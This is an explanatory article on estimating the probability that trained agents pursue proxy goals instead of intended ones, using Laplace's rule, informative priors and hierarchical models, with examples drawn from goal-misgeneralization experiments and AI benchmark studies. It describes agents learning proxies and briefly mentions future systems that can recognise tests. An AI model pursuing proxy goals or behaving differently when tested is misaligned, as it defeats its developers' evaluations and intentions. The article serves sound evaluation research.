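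Two other priors are common. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. It is attractive because it leads to the same conclusions whether one works with probabilities, odds or some other scale. A uniform prior lacks this property because a distribution that is flat in probability isn't flat in log-odds. The Haldane prior has no pseudocounts.

| Prior | Pseudocounts (proxy, intended) | Six in eight | 95% credible interval | Six in six |
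|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1, 1 | 70% | 40 to 93% | 88% |
| Jeffreys | ½, ½ | 72% | 41 to 94% | 93% |
| Haldane | 0, 0 | 75% | 42 to 96% | 100% |

With six cases in eight, the choice of variant makes little difference to the estimate. Coding decisions change it more. Laplace's rule gives 60% if the 25-step Monster Gridworld agents count as intended, and 78% if the 100-step version is left out.

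With six out of six, the priors' estimates diverge. The Haldane prior gives the raw share, 100%, which is the certainty the rule was meant to prevent. Strictly speaking, it gives no estimate in this case, because the area under its posterior curve is infinite and can't be rescaled to 100%. This makes it a bad choice for small sets of cases, where unanimous results are common.

Haldane also proposed a rule of succession, which is different from the Haldane prior. As Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) explain in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, it gives a general law, such as "agents trained this way always pursue the proxy", a prior probability of one half and uses the uniform prior only if the law is false. This answers an old objection to Laplace's rule, which can never make a general law probable, however many cases support it. After six proxy cases in six, Laplace's rule gives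 only an even chance that the next seven will all be proxy cases, and the chance of an unbroken run shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

Six proxy cases in a row are seven times as likely under the law as under the uniform prior, so the law's probability rises from 1/2 to 7/8. The next case is then a proxy case with probability

7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 7/8 = 63/64

or about 98%. The probability of seven more in a row is 94%, up from 50%. If the prior for a law is split evenly between "always the proxy" and "always the intended goal", the estimate for the next case is 97%.

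These figures hold only if there are no exceptions. One case of intended behaviour refutes the law, and Haldane's rule then gives the same probability as Laplace's, which is 78% after six proxy cases in seven. The comparison arms did produce intended behaviour, so a law covering all eight setups is already false. An analyst who applies Haldane's rule to the headline arms alone would be 98% confident of a proxy because they left out the comparison arms.

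### How many outcomes are there?

In 1924 the English logician W. E. Johnson extended Laplace's rule to any number of outcomes. If there are k categories and n_j of the n cases fall in category j, the next case falls there with probability

(n_j + 1) / (n + k)

This creates a problem for the running example, because the six proxies can be sorted into three kinds. Two are places (the right-hand end of the level and the corner of the maze), two are useful objects (keys and shields), and two involve relying on someone else (asking a question and following a partner). Together with the intended goal, they make four categories of two cases each, which lowers the probability of the intended goal from 3/10 to 3/12, or 25%. With nine kinds of proxy instead of three, the probability would be 3/18, or 17%.

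Adding categories lowers the prior for the intended goal even though the agents are the same. Each extra category adds one imaginary proxy case, so the prior drops from 1/2 with two categories to 1/4 with four and 1/10 with ten, before any real case is counted. In the ten-category version, six kinds of proxy have no real cases, yet together they receive 6/18, or a third, of the probability merely because somebody listed them. By listing more proxies, an analyst could push the probability of the intended goal as close to zero as they liked.

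Johnson later allowed other pseudocounts, and a still more general version lets them differ between categories. If category j has a_j pseudocounts and all categories together have A, the probability is

(n_j + a_j) / (n + A)

This lets the analyst divide outcomes without changing the total. If the intended goal gets one pseudocount and three kinds of proxy share another equally, the intended goal again has probability 3/10, and each kind of proxy has (2 + 1/3) / 10, or about 23%. This is the right version for estimating whether an agent will pursue its intended goal. The analyst first sets the prior for "intended" against "any proxy", and divides the proxy share only if they need to know which proxy to test for. Another response to the same difficulty is to carry a set of priors through the calculation, as the imprecise Dirichlet model does.

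Even then, the list of proxies will be incomplete. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Zabell, 1991) points out that the classical rules assume the list of possible kinds is fixed in advance, which is often unrealistic. An evaluator who needs to predict which proxy the agent will pursue should reserve some of the probability assigned to proxies for ones not on the list.

### Choosing the starting point

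If one half is an arbitrary starting probability, it makes sense to choose a better one. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, did this for the different question of when AI would be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. It counts each year of research since 1956 as a trial that could have succeeded. Under Laplace's rule, the field's founders would have had a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurdly high for such an ambitious project.

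Davidson replaces Laplace's pseudocounts with two numbers that are easier to think about. The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial, before any results. The number of virtual successes is the pseudocount for success, and it controls how quickly the estimate moves. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures in a row the probability of success on the next trial is

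1 / (N + n/v)

Suppose the probability of success on the first trial is 1/100. After 100 failures it falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1,100 with a tenth of one. Davidson finds the last two updates unreasonable and prefers between a half and one virtual success. More virtual successes would be appropriate if the trials closely resembled a group of well-understood past cases, and fewer if the relevant past cases were mixed. The eight setups are very mixed, which is a reason to keep the pseudocounts small.

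To use the method on a record that contains both outcomes, let f be the first-trial probability of a proxy. The same beta distribution gives

P(next case is a proxy case) = (v + s) / (v/f + n)

Laplace's rule is the special case with f = 1/2 and v = 1. The table shows how six in eight changes under other starting points. The middle column follows Davidson in fixing the number of virtual successes at one, which here means one imaginary proxy case. The last column fixes the total number of imaginary cases at two.

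| First-trial probability of a proxy | One imaginary proxy case | Two imaginary cases in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 62% |
| 20% | 54% | 64% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 76% | 76% |

A 10% starting probability that the agent pursues a proxy can rise to 39% or 62% on the same eight real cases, depending on the number of imaginary cases in the prior. With one imaginary proxy case, a 10% starting point requires nine imaginary intended cases. Those ten outweigh the eight real cases and give 39%, whereas a total of two imaginary cases gives 62%. Davidson's parameters suit a long run of failures at something difficult. For a small mixed record, it is safer to fix the total number of imaginary cases, so that the starting point and the confidence in it are separate choices.

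Choosing the starting point is harder. Davidson uses reference classes, which are groups of past cases that can supply a base rate. They include technologies that a scientific field was explicitly trying to build, and mathematical conjectures, of which roughly one in 170 was solved per year. From four such classes he derives a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 per year, though he calls all the arguments fairly weak. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, notes that the framework relies heavily on this starting point and on a subjective choice of reference classes. Goal misgeneralization doesn't have even the kind of data available for conjectures, so any starting point other than one half needs an explicit argument, and the table shows how much the starting point affects the estimate.

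### What counts as a trial

When trials have no natural size, the result of Laplace's rule also depends on the size chosen. The 91% chance of success within ten years assumes one-year trials. With two-year trials it becomes 83%, and with monthly trials 99%.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, use two imaginary seismologists, Ada and Byron, to explain why the rule's answer depends on how the record is divided into trials. Their region has gone ten years without an earthquake. Ada treats the decade as one trial and gets a probability of 2/3 for another quiet decade. Byron treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or about 52%. Their answers differ because they started from different priors. Before looking at the record, Ada gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2, while Byron, who started with an even chance of an earthquake each year, gave it 1/11.

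Their solution is to do away with trials and count events against elapsed time. With S events in T years, the probability of none in the next t years is

(1 + t/T)^−(S + 1)

For the quiet decade this is 1/2, the value that Byron's method approaches as he divides the decade into smaller and smaller intervals. Changing the unit from years to months multiplies t and T by the same factor, so the answer does not change.

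Training setups can be subdivided too, and the estimate depends on which ones are. Suppose a team counts CoinRun with a fixed coin as ten variants with different background art, and agents pursue the proxy in all ten. The record grows from six in eight to 15 in 17, and Laplace's rule gives 16/19, or 84%. Suppose instead that the team keeps CoinRun as one case and counts Monster Gridworld with 100-step episodes as ten variants, with lengths of 100, 101, 102 steps and so on, and agents pursue the intended goal in all ten. The record is then six in 17, and the estimate is 7/19, or 37%.

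The estimate also looks more precise than it is. With ten CoinRun variants, the credible interval narrows from 40–93% to 65–96%, even though the team has learned almost nothing about other environments.

The seismologists could use elapsed time, whose total stays the same however they divide it. Setups have no obvious equivalent. The closest substitute is to fix the total weight of each environment, so that ten variants count as a tenth of a case each and the estimate stays at 70%. This treats the variants as perfect copies, which is too strict if they differ in ways that matter, but treating them as ten independent cases is usually much less accurate.

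### Testing the assumptions

The two versions of CoinRun show that the eight setups do not share one proxy rate. If a new setup comes from the same population as the eight, the 70% can still be used to predict a single run, because that prediction needs only the population's average rate, which θ can represent. The 40–93% interval is more of a problem. It describes uncertainty about the average, and a new setup's own rate could easily lie outside it. In the earlier population B, every setup's rate lies outside it, since each is 0 or 100%. A hierarchical model can represent this variation because it lets each setup have its own rate.

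Exchangeability is harder to justify. Someone who read descriptions of the eight setups without the results, and guessed at random which two produced the intended behaviour, would be right one time in 28. Someone who understood why separating situations matter would readily pick CoinRun with random coins first, and quite possibly the longer Monster Gridworld episodes second. If the descriptions help predict the results, the cases are not exchangeable for a person who has read them.

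The order of the cases matters too. Researchers add comparison arms to remove a failure, so a proxy result in one arm makes an intended result more likely in the next. Laplace's rule can't represent this pattern, because under it each proxy case raises the probability of another. The logician John Venn raised this kind of objection in the nineteenth century, with examples in which past successes make another success less likely.

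The rule also assumes that the analyst would have seen each case however it turned out. This assumption fails in a small way when forecasters start their observation period at the first recorded pandemic, because the period is then bound to contain at least one. Sevilla and Erdil leave that pandemic out of the count when estimating how frequent pandemics are, since "an event of probability 1 carries no information".

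If each of the 2022 papers was bound to contain at least one proxy case, the corresponding adjustment is to drop one such case from each. That leaves four proxy cases in six, which gives an estimate of 5/8, or 63%. If all six headline cases were bound to be there, only the two comparison arms count, and zero in two gives 1/4, or 25%. The 25% estimate is no more trustworthy than the 70% one, since the comparison arms were also selected. Adding more cases chosen in the same way wouldn't help. Sixty proxy cases in 80 would give 74% with a much narrower interval, but it would still be centred on the rate that the selection produced.

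### When the rule is good enough

Laplace's rule gives a reasonable first estimate when the analyst knows little that distinguishes the new agent from the documented ones, each case comes from a different environment, and the rules for classifying cases were set before anyone calculated the estimate. The analyst should use two outcomes, "intended" and "proxy", however many proxies are conceivable.

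The rule also limits how much one more case can change the estimate. If the next setup yields a proxy-pursuing agent, the estimate rises from 70% to 73%, and if it yields the intended behaviour, the estimate falls to 64%. An evaluator may make the same decision about whether to run a costly separating test on a new agent at all three figures, in which case a more elaborate model isn't worth the trouble.

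For the eight setups, 70% is most useful as a baseline. When a more careful model gives 45% or 85%, its author should be able to trace the difference to a particular assumption, such as a lower starting point or a correction for selection. If they can't, the model probably contains a mistake.

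## Pooling dissimilar cases in a hierarchical model

A hierarchical model, unlike Laplace's rule, gives each setup its own proxy rate and also describes how much the rates vary. Results from one setup can then inform the estimate for another, even if their rates differ.

### How the model works

Suppose a team trains n_i agents in setup i, each with its own random seed, and the setup's proxy rate is θ_i. The number of agents that pursue the proxy, y_i, follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n_i tosses of a biased coin:

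y_i ~ Binomial(n_i, θ_i)

The rates themselves come from a population of setups. Statisticians often describe this population in log-odds, the natural logarithm of θ / (1 − θ), because a rate has to stay between 0 and 1 while log-odds can take any value. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 75% has 1.10 and 25% has −1.10. The model assumes that the setups' log-odds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation τ:

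log(θ_i / (1 − θ_i)) ~ Normal(μ, τ)

The between-case spread is τ. If μ is 1.10 and τ is 0, every setup has a rate of 75%. If τ is 1, about 95% of setups have rates between 30% and 96%, and the average rate drops to 71%. The average drops because, starting from 75%, an increase in log-odds raises the rate less than an equal decrease lowers it. Both μ and τ are unknown and need priors, and with only a few cases the prior for τ has a large effect.

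A run in this model is a trained agent, so the 100 test episodes of the Cultural Transmission agent count as one run.

A common alternative describes the population with a beta distribution:

θ_i ~ Beta(mκ, (1 − m)κ)

Here m is the average rate, and κ measures how alike the setups are. The variance of the rates is m(1 − m) / (κ + 1), so a large κ means a small spread. The beta distribution in this model describes real differences between setups, whereas in Laplace's rule it described uncertainty about one shared rate.

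The beta version is convenient because, once m and κ are fixed, the estimate for each setup needs only simple arithmetic:

estimate for setup i = (y_i + κm) / (n_i + κ)

The population acts as κ pseudocounts. The log-odds version needs a computer, but it is easier to extend with predictors, such as whether the designers varied the coin's position.

### No pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling

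The table shows invented results from five setups. The partial-pooling column uses the beta version with m = 60% and κ = 2, which adds 1.2 imaginary proxy runs and 0.8 imaginary intended runs to each setup.

| Setup | Proxy runs | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 2 | 100% | 48% | 80% |
| 2 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 48% | 96% |
| 3 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 48% | 60% |
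| 4 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 48% | 31% |
| 5 | 8 of 40 | 20% | 48% | 22% |
| New setup | None yet | No estimate | 48% | 60% |

Without pooling, the estimate for each setup uses only that setup's own runs, so two proxy runs out of two give the same estimate as 20 out of 20. This approach also can't give the evaluator the estimate they want, which is for a new setup.

Complete pooling combines all the runs, as if τ were 0, and gives every setup an estimate of 37/77, or 48%. Setup 5 supplies more than half of the runs and pulls the estimate well below 60%, the average of the five raw rates. Counting each Monster Gridworld agent as a separate case caused the same problem earlier.

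Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the setup's own rate, with weight n_i / (n_i + κ), and the population average. For setup 1 this weight is one half, so its estimate falls from 100% to 80%. Setup 2 has ten times as many runs, so its estimate falls only to 96%. A full analysis would also estimate m and κ from the counts. With κ = 20, the estimate for setup 1 would fall to 64%.

The classic test of this method, in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975), used the batting records of 18 baseball players from early in the 1970 season to predict how they would do later. A tutorial for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, analyses the same data with both versions of the hierarchical model. Roberto Clemente had 18 hits in his first 45 at-bats, or 40%. The beta version lowered the estimate of his hit rate to 32%, and the log-odds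 version lowered it to 29%. He got hits in 35% of his at-bats over the rest of the season.

Across all 18 players, the beta version's squared prediction errors total a little over a third of those for the raw averages. Predicting 27% for every player works about as well, because most of the players turned out to be close in ability.

The spread is also hard to estimate from these data. Even with 810 at-bats, the 80% credible interval for κ runs from about 25 to over 200. At the lower end, the population counts about half as much as a player's own 45 at-bats, and at the upper end it counts nearly five times as much as them.

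### How precisely the average can be known

Suppose a team trains N agents in each of M setups and averages the M observed rates. This average can differ from the population's average rate because the M setups may have unusually high or low true rates, and because chance makes each observed rate differ from its setup's true rate.

For a setup with true rate θ, the variance due to chance is θ(1 − θ)/N. Let w be the average of this quantity over the population. An observed rate then has variance τ² + w, and averaging M independent setups divides that by M:

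variance of the average = (τ² + w) / M

In this formula, τ² is the variance of the rates, not of their log-odds. A log-odds spread of 1 centred on 75% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points in the rate, so τ² would be about 0.03 here.

Training more agents per setup reduces w but not τ². The two imaginary populations from earlier are the extreme cases. Every setup in A has a rate of 75%, while each setup in B has a rate of either 0% or 100%. With eight setups and 100 agents in each, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 1.5 percentage points in A and 15 in B, where one agent per setup would have been just as informative.

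Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive this formula for tests of AI agents and illustrate it with a simulation. They drew success probabilities for 20 tasks at random between 0 and 1, then simulated 20 attempts at each. The average success rate was 48%. Its standard error was 0.073 when they kept the attempts grouped by task, and 0.025 when they treated all 400 attempts as independent. The second figure kept shrinking as they increased the attempts to 100 per task, although there were still only 20 tasks. For 20 tasks with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formula implies a standard error of about 0.065 even with unlimited attempts.

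#### The design effect

The loss of information can also be expressed as a design effect, the factor by which grouping raises the variance. Let ρ be the correlation between two runs of the same setup, which equals τ² / (m(1 − m)) on the rate scale. Since θ(1 − θ) averages m(1 − m) − τ² over the population, the variance formula can be rewritten as

variance of the average = [m(1 − m) / MN] × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

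The first bracket is the variance that MN independent runs would give, and the second is the design effect. With eight setups, 100 runs in each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 50.5, so the 800 runs are equivalent to 800/50.5, or about 16, independent observations. Ten runs per setup would be equivalent to about 15, and adding more runs to the same eight setups could not raise the number above 16.

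Suppose a lab can train 24 agents and the correlation is again 0.5. One agent in each of 24 setups is equivalent to 24 independent observations, two agents in each of 12 setups to 16, and eight agents in each of three setups to about five. If adding a setup takes no more resources than adding a seed, training one agent per setup gives the best estimate of the average but no information about the spread.

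### Why single outcomes don't reveal the spread

Documented cases usually come with a single code per setup, "proxy" or "intended". These codes contain no information about τ, the spread across setups, beyond what the average rate implies, so fitting a hierarchical model to them does not give a sound estimate of τ.

To see why, take any distribution of rates across setups and let m be its average. An agent from a randomly chosen setup pursues the proxy with probability m, because that is what averaging θ over the distribution gives. It pursues the intended goal with probability 1 − m. If M independent setups yield s proxy outcomes, the likelihood is

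m^s (1 − m)^(M − s)

This expression depends on the distribution only through its average, m, so any two populations with the same average have the same likelihood, however different their spreads.

Six proxy cases in eight have a likelihood of 0.75^6 × 0.25^2, or 0.011, in both population A and population B. In the log-odds model, μ = 1.10 with τ = 0 and μ = 1.78 with τ = 2 give the same likelihood because both give an average rate of 75%.

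A mixed population would add scatter to measurements such as people's heights, but yes-or-no outcomes can't show this. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that the mean of such an outcome completely determines its variance. In the formula for the variance of the average, τ² likewise cancels out when N is 1, leaving m(1 − m)/M.

Statistical software will still print an estimate of τ with a credible interval. If the priors for the average rate and the spread are independent, the posterior for the spread is identical to its prior. If the model instead has separate priors on μ and τ, the estimate of τ may move a little because both parameters affect the average rate, but this movement isn't evidence that setups differ.

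With a uniform prior on the average rate, the earlier estimate of 70% for the next setup therefore stands, whatever the spread.

The spread matters once someone has tested an agent from the new setup. Suppose the average rate is exactly 70% and the first agent pursues the proxy. The probability that a second agent from the same setup also pursues it is then 70% if all setups are alike, 80% if κ is 2, and nearly 100% if κ is close to 0.

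#### What a second run adds

Two agents from the same setup both pursue the proxy with probability m² + τ², where τ² is again on the rate scale, so how often seeds agree helps estimate the spread. Two agents from the same setup disagree 37.5% of the time in population A and never in population B.

If a team trained two agents in each of the eight setups, and both agents pursued the proxy in six setups and the intended goal in the other two, the results would favour population B over A by 90 to 1. The team would learn more about the spread from those 16 agents than from a million setups with one agent each.

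Many runs of a single setup don't solve the problem either. The 1,000 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained in a simplified maze are good evidence about that maze, but not about how much it differs from CoinRun. The ten models that Mishra and colleagues trained with three seeds each are more useful because their results can be compared both within and between starting models.

Perfect agreement within setups also makes the log-odds hard to estimate. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI editing of large program files, reports that a model's runs were all correct or all incorrect in 81.9% of the combinations of task and test condition. The paper notes that the usual log-odds model has no finite best estimate for those tasks, because moving the log-odds further from zero always improves the fit, so the study modelled the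 probabilities directly. A Bayesian analyst can keep the log-odds model by using priors that rule out extreme values, but the priors then largely determine how close the estimates are to 0 or 100%.

### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

AI evaluators deal with the same structure when they test a model on many questions from a few subjects, or on repeated attempts at a few tasks. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a hierarchical modelling package from the UK AI Security Institute. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, got about 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items right. Adding up all the items gives about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two subjects' scores, and its interval includes both.

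Their settings wouldn't suit a handful of cases. They gave the spread between subjects a prior that puts about 95% of its weight below 0.2 in log-odds. Thousands of items per subject can override such a prior, but eight yes-or-no outcomes could not, so the result would be close to complete pooling.

Bowyer and colleagues used simulations to check how well standard error bars work on small benchmarks. If a model answers every question correctly, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the model's success rate were certain. When questions came in groups and data were scarce, the standard correction for grouping produced intervals that contained the true value less often than they should have. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with three simpler methods and finds that the hierarchical models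 give the most stable estimates on a benchmark for AI agents. It also notes that AI evaluators still rarely use such models.

Other recent work adapts the model to particular kinds of dependence:

- *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts with similar meanings and gives each group one success rate. The same approach would stop ten CoinRun variants with different background art from counting as ten cases.
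- *DEPART* (2026) separates differences between languages from differences that appear only with a particular model or benchmark. Many of its combinations of language and benchmark have a single trial, but each observation is an accuracy score, so the proof about yes-or-no outcomes doesn't apply.
- *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) combines a hierarchical beta model with a set of priors instead of a single one.
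- *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) models how 72 separately trained language models generalise grammatical rules, with three seeds for each combination of language and training condition. It includes one term for each trained model and another for each test item.

*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* is the closest of these to goal misgeneralization. The term for each trained model keeps a thousand test items given to one model from counting as evidence about a thousand models. A study of proxy goals could use the same structure, with test episodes grouped by agent and agents grouped by setup.

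#### A prior that supplies the answer

A hierarchical model can also look better than it is. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give a constructed example with two models and three tasks. The models were equally good at two of the tasks. On the third, which had only 200 questions, model B's true success rate was 52.5% and model A's was 50%. An interval from resampling the data did not show which model was better on average, while the hierarchical model correctly favoured B.

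Its priors, however, had the weight of about 4,000 observations for each model and were centred on 50% for A and 52.5% for B. The analysts had built the right answer into the model before fitting it to any data. Someone estimating a proxy rate from eight cases could accidentally build in an answer with far fewer pseudocounts.

#### When more tasks don't help

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied what limits the reliability of AI agent leaderboard rankings. An agent's score depends on the underlying model, the tasks, and the scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and take actions. They fitted hierarchical models to results from nine benchmarks, most of which used only two or three scaffolds, and to a second collection of benchmarks. They measured reliability as the squared correlation (from 0 to 1) between the observed scores and the lasting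 differences between models that the ranking is meant to capture.

On the nine benchmarks, adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Extra tasks reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but they don't average out the differences that arise because some models do better with particular scaffolds. Spreading the same number of tasks across nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

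The same reasoning applies to proxy goals, with seeds in place of tasks and environments in place of benchmarks. After a few seeds per setup, training agents in another environment is usually a better use of the budget than adding more seeds. Hardy and colleagues caution that their result assumes the benchmarks are similarly informative and adding one requires no setup work. Building a new environment with a plausible proxy can take much more work than changing a seed.

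They also warn that hierarchical priors can produce estimates for comparisons that the data barely support. If two groups of results have no models or scaffolds in common, the priors can't provide a basis for comparing them. The 2022 experiments have a similar weakness. The language model that evaluated expressions was never tested in CoinRun, and the CoinRun agents can't do arithmetic. If their outcomes differ, we can't tell from the data whether the cause is the environment, the type of agent or the training method.

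### Pooling cases that seem to have nothing in common

The hierarchical model assumes that the setups are exchangeable, given the information it includes about them. It doesn't assume that they fail for the same reason or at similar rates. It is reasonable to object that a character that runs past a coin can't tell us much about a language model that outputs the question "What's 6?", or vice versa. But if the rates vary widely and there are enough runs to show it, τ will be large and each setup's estimate will depend mostly on its own runs.

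Medical researchers make the same assumption when they test one treatment on several types of a disease. *Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Binary Responses* (Brock, 2023) describes a method that Thall and colleagues developed in 2003 and applied to sarcoma, a group of cancers. The method assumes that the treatment may work better in some types than in others, but a good result in one type still raises expectations for the rest. *Aspirin*, a worked example that combines six studies of heart-attack patients, explains that pulling each study's estimate towards the common mean increases precision but introduces some bias.

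A recent biology trial pooled tasks that differ about as much as the eight setups do. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices five laboratory tasks, from using a pipette to producing a virus. Some participants could use language models and the others had only the internet. The main analysis found no statistically significant difference on any task. The researchers then fitted a hierarchical model, which they hadn't planned in advance, to predict the effect on a new task of the same general kind. The model predicted that participants with language models would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval runs from a moderate disadvantage to a large benefit, which is reasonable given only five dissimilar tasks. Other versions of the model gave similar pooled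 estimates but different estimates for individual tasks.

To estimate a probability for a new setup that has no runs of its own, an evaluator needs documented cases that are relevant to it. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein proved that, for three or more averages with normally distributed errors, shrinking the estimates lowers their total expected squared error, even if the quantities are unrelated. But this guarantee covers only the total error for quantities that someone has already measured, so it doesn't extend to the new setup, and any one of the estimates may get worse.

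#### What the model does assume

The most demanding assumption is that the new setup comes from the same population as the documented ones. The setups must also be independent given the population, which is doubtful because four of the eight share code. Adding a level for the research team could represent this overlap, but two teams are far too few to estimate how much teams differ.

The estimate also depends on the assumed shape of the population. A normal distribution of log-odds has a single peak, so if half of all setups had rates near 20% and the other half near 80%, the model would wrongly place many setups in between. Data with only one outcome per setup could never reveal this error.

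#### When to refuse

One way to decide whether two setups belong in the same model is to imagine that 50 new agents trained in one of them all pursued the proxy. If this wouldn't change the estimate for the other setup, the two shouldn't be pooled. Most people would probably raise their estimate for Maze after such a result in CoinRun, since both involve an agent that learned a location instead of an object. The link from CoinRun to the prompted language model in Evaluating Expressions is weaker, but leaving that case out only lowers the estimate under Laplace's rule from 70% (six proxy cases in eight) to 67% (five in seven).

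Pooling is harder to defend when a known feature distinguishes the outcomes. Both setups with intended behaviour included a useful number of separating situations in training, while the six proxy setups had few or none. Laplace's rule gives a 25% probability of proxy behaviour for the first group and 88% for the second, so an evaluator who knows which group a new agent belongs to shouldn't use the pooled 70%. The model should either include the feature as a predictor or estimate the groups separately.

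Cases also shouldn't be pooled if "proxy" means something different in each. In Keys and Chests, for example, much of the loss was only delay. An evaluator who cares only about complete failure to pursue the intended goal should recode Keys and Chests or drop it before fitting any model.

Finally, the agent may be too unlike the documented ones to pool with them. A forecaster has no good reason to treat a future system that can recognise tests as another draw from a population of small game agents. A larger τ won't fix this, because τ describes variation around the population's average, and that average may be wrong for such a system. In that case, the forecaster should start from a wide prior and use the eight cases only as evidence that the failure can happen.

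## Setting the between-case spread when cases are few

Because the eight setups have only one code each, we can't estimate the between-case spread τ from them, and its prior has to come from elsewhere. With a uniform prior on the average rate, the choice of prior for τ doesn't change the 70% estimate for a single run, but it largely determines the range in which a new setup's own rate could lie.

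Suppose the median setup has a proxy rate of 70%, or 0.85 in log-odds. Then about 95% of setups have log-odds within 1.96τ of 0.85.

| τ | Rates of 95% of setups | Setups where most agents pursue the intended goal | Most that all other setups can be worth, in agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47 to 86% | 5% | 19 |
| 1 | 25 to 94% | 20% | 5 |
| 2 | 4 to 99% | 34% | 1 |

The last column uses a calculation adapted from *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020). On the log-odds scale, even unlimited data on other setups would be only as informative about a new setup as training 1 / (θ(1 − θ)τ²) agents in it, where θ is the rate, here 70%. If τ is 2, that is about one agent.

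Adding cases doesn't narrow the range much either. If a team knew τ and the exact rates of M setups, the variance of a new setup's log-odds would be τ²(1 + 1/M), where the 1/M comes from uncertainty about the average. Going from eight setups to infinitely many would narrow the range by about 6%.

### Why a few cases barely estimate τ

A few setups give only a rough estimate of τ, even if a team has trained enough agents to know each setup's rate exactly. If the log-odds of those rates have a standard deviation of 1 across the team's setups, the 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 0.5 to 6.3 with three setups, from 0.66 to 2.0 with eight, and from 0.69 to 1.8 with ten. With a median rate of 70%, a τ of 0.66 would put most setups' rates between 39% and 89%, while a τ of 2.0 would put most between 4% and 99%.

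Real teams train few agents per setup, and chance then obscures the spread. Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity*, give the usual estimate for two studies:

τ² = ((y₁ − y₂)² − s₁² − s₂²) / 2

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two results, s₁ and s₂ are their standard errors, and a negative answer counts as zero. If seven of ten agents pursue the proxy in one setup and five of ten in another, the formula gives a τ of 0, which amounts to complete pooling. With eight of ten in the first setup, τ would be 0.67.

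In simulations of two trials with 25 patients each, the estimate of the between-trial spread, τ, was zero 47% of the time when the true value was 0.5, and 29% of the time when it was 1. Medical statisticians have studied this problem longest because they face it so often. *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package* (Röver, 2017) cites surveys of the Cochrane Library, a large archive of medical reviews, in which the median meta-analysis combined three studies and 57% of the estimates of τ were zero.

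A Bayesian analysis avoids falsely estimating the between-study spread, τ, as zero, but with so few studies its estimate mostly reflects the prior. In *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases*, Friede, Röver and colleagues (2015) analysed trials of an immunosuppressant in children with liver transplants. They tried three priors for τ, one of them uniform from 0 to 4. For the six studies that reported acute rejection, the upper limit of the 95% credible interval for τ was 0.86, 1.26 or 1.85, depending on the prior. For the three that reported steroid-resistant rejection, it was 0.94, 1.65 or 3.37.

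### Priors that medical statisticians recommend

In most of this work, τ describes how much a treatment's effect varies between trials. Each trial's odds ratio is the odds of an event, such as organ rejection, in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group, and τ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of that ratio across trials. Röver, Bender and colleagues repeat an older rule of thumb that, on this scale, values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5 are reasonable, values from 0.5 to 1 are fairly high, and values above 1 are fairly extreme.

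The usual prior for τ is a half-normal distribution, the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero. It treats small values of τ as about equally likely and large ones as increasingly unlikely. A half-Cauchy distribution also peaks at zero but has a much heavier tail, so surprising data can override it more easily. The table gives the scale of each prior in brackets. Its last column shows the range that would contain a new setup's rate with 95% probability if the median setup had a rate of 70%.

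| Prior for τ | Median τ | 95% range of τ | Rate of a new setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal (0.5) | 0.34 | 0.02 to 1.12 | 44 to 87% |
| Half-normal (1.0) | 0.67 | 0.03 to 2.24 | 21 to 95% |
| Half-normal (2.0) | 1.35 | 0.06 to 4.48 | 3 to 99% |
| Half-Cauchy (0.5) | 0.50 | 0.02 to 12.7 | 1% to over 99% |
| Half-Cauchy (1.0) | 1.00 | 0.04 to 25.5 | Under 0.1% to over 99.9% |

When there are only two studies, Friede and colleagues recommend a Bayesian analysis with the half-normal (0.5) prior, or with the half-normal (1.0) prior if the studies could differ very widely. They recommend the same two priors in their paper on rare diseases, where they simulated three to ten studies.

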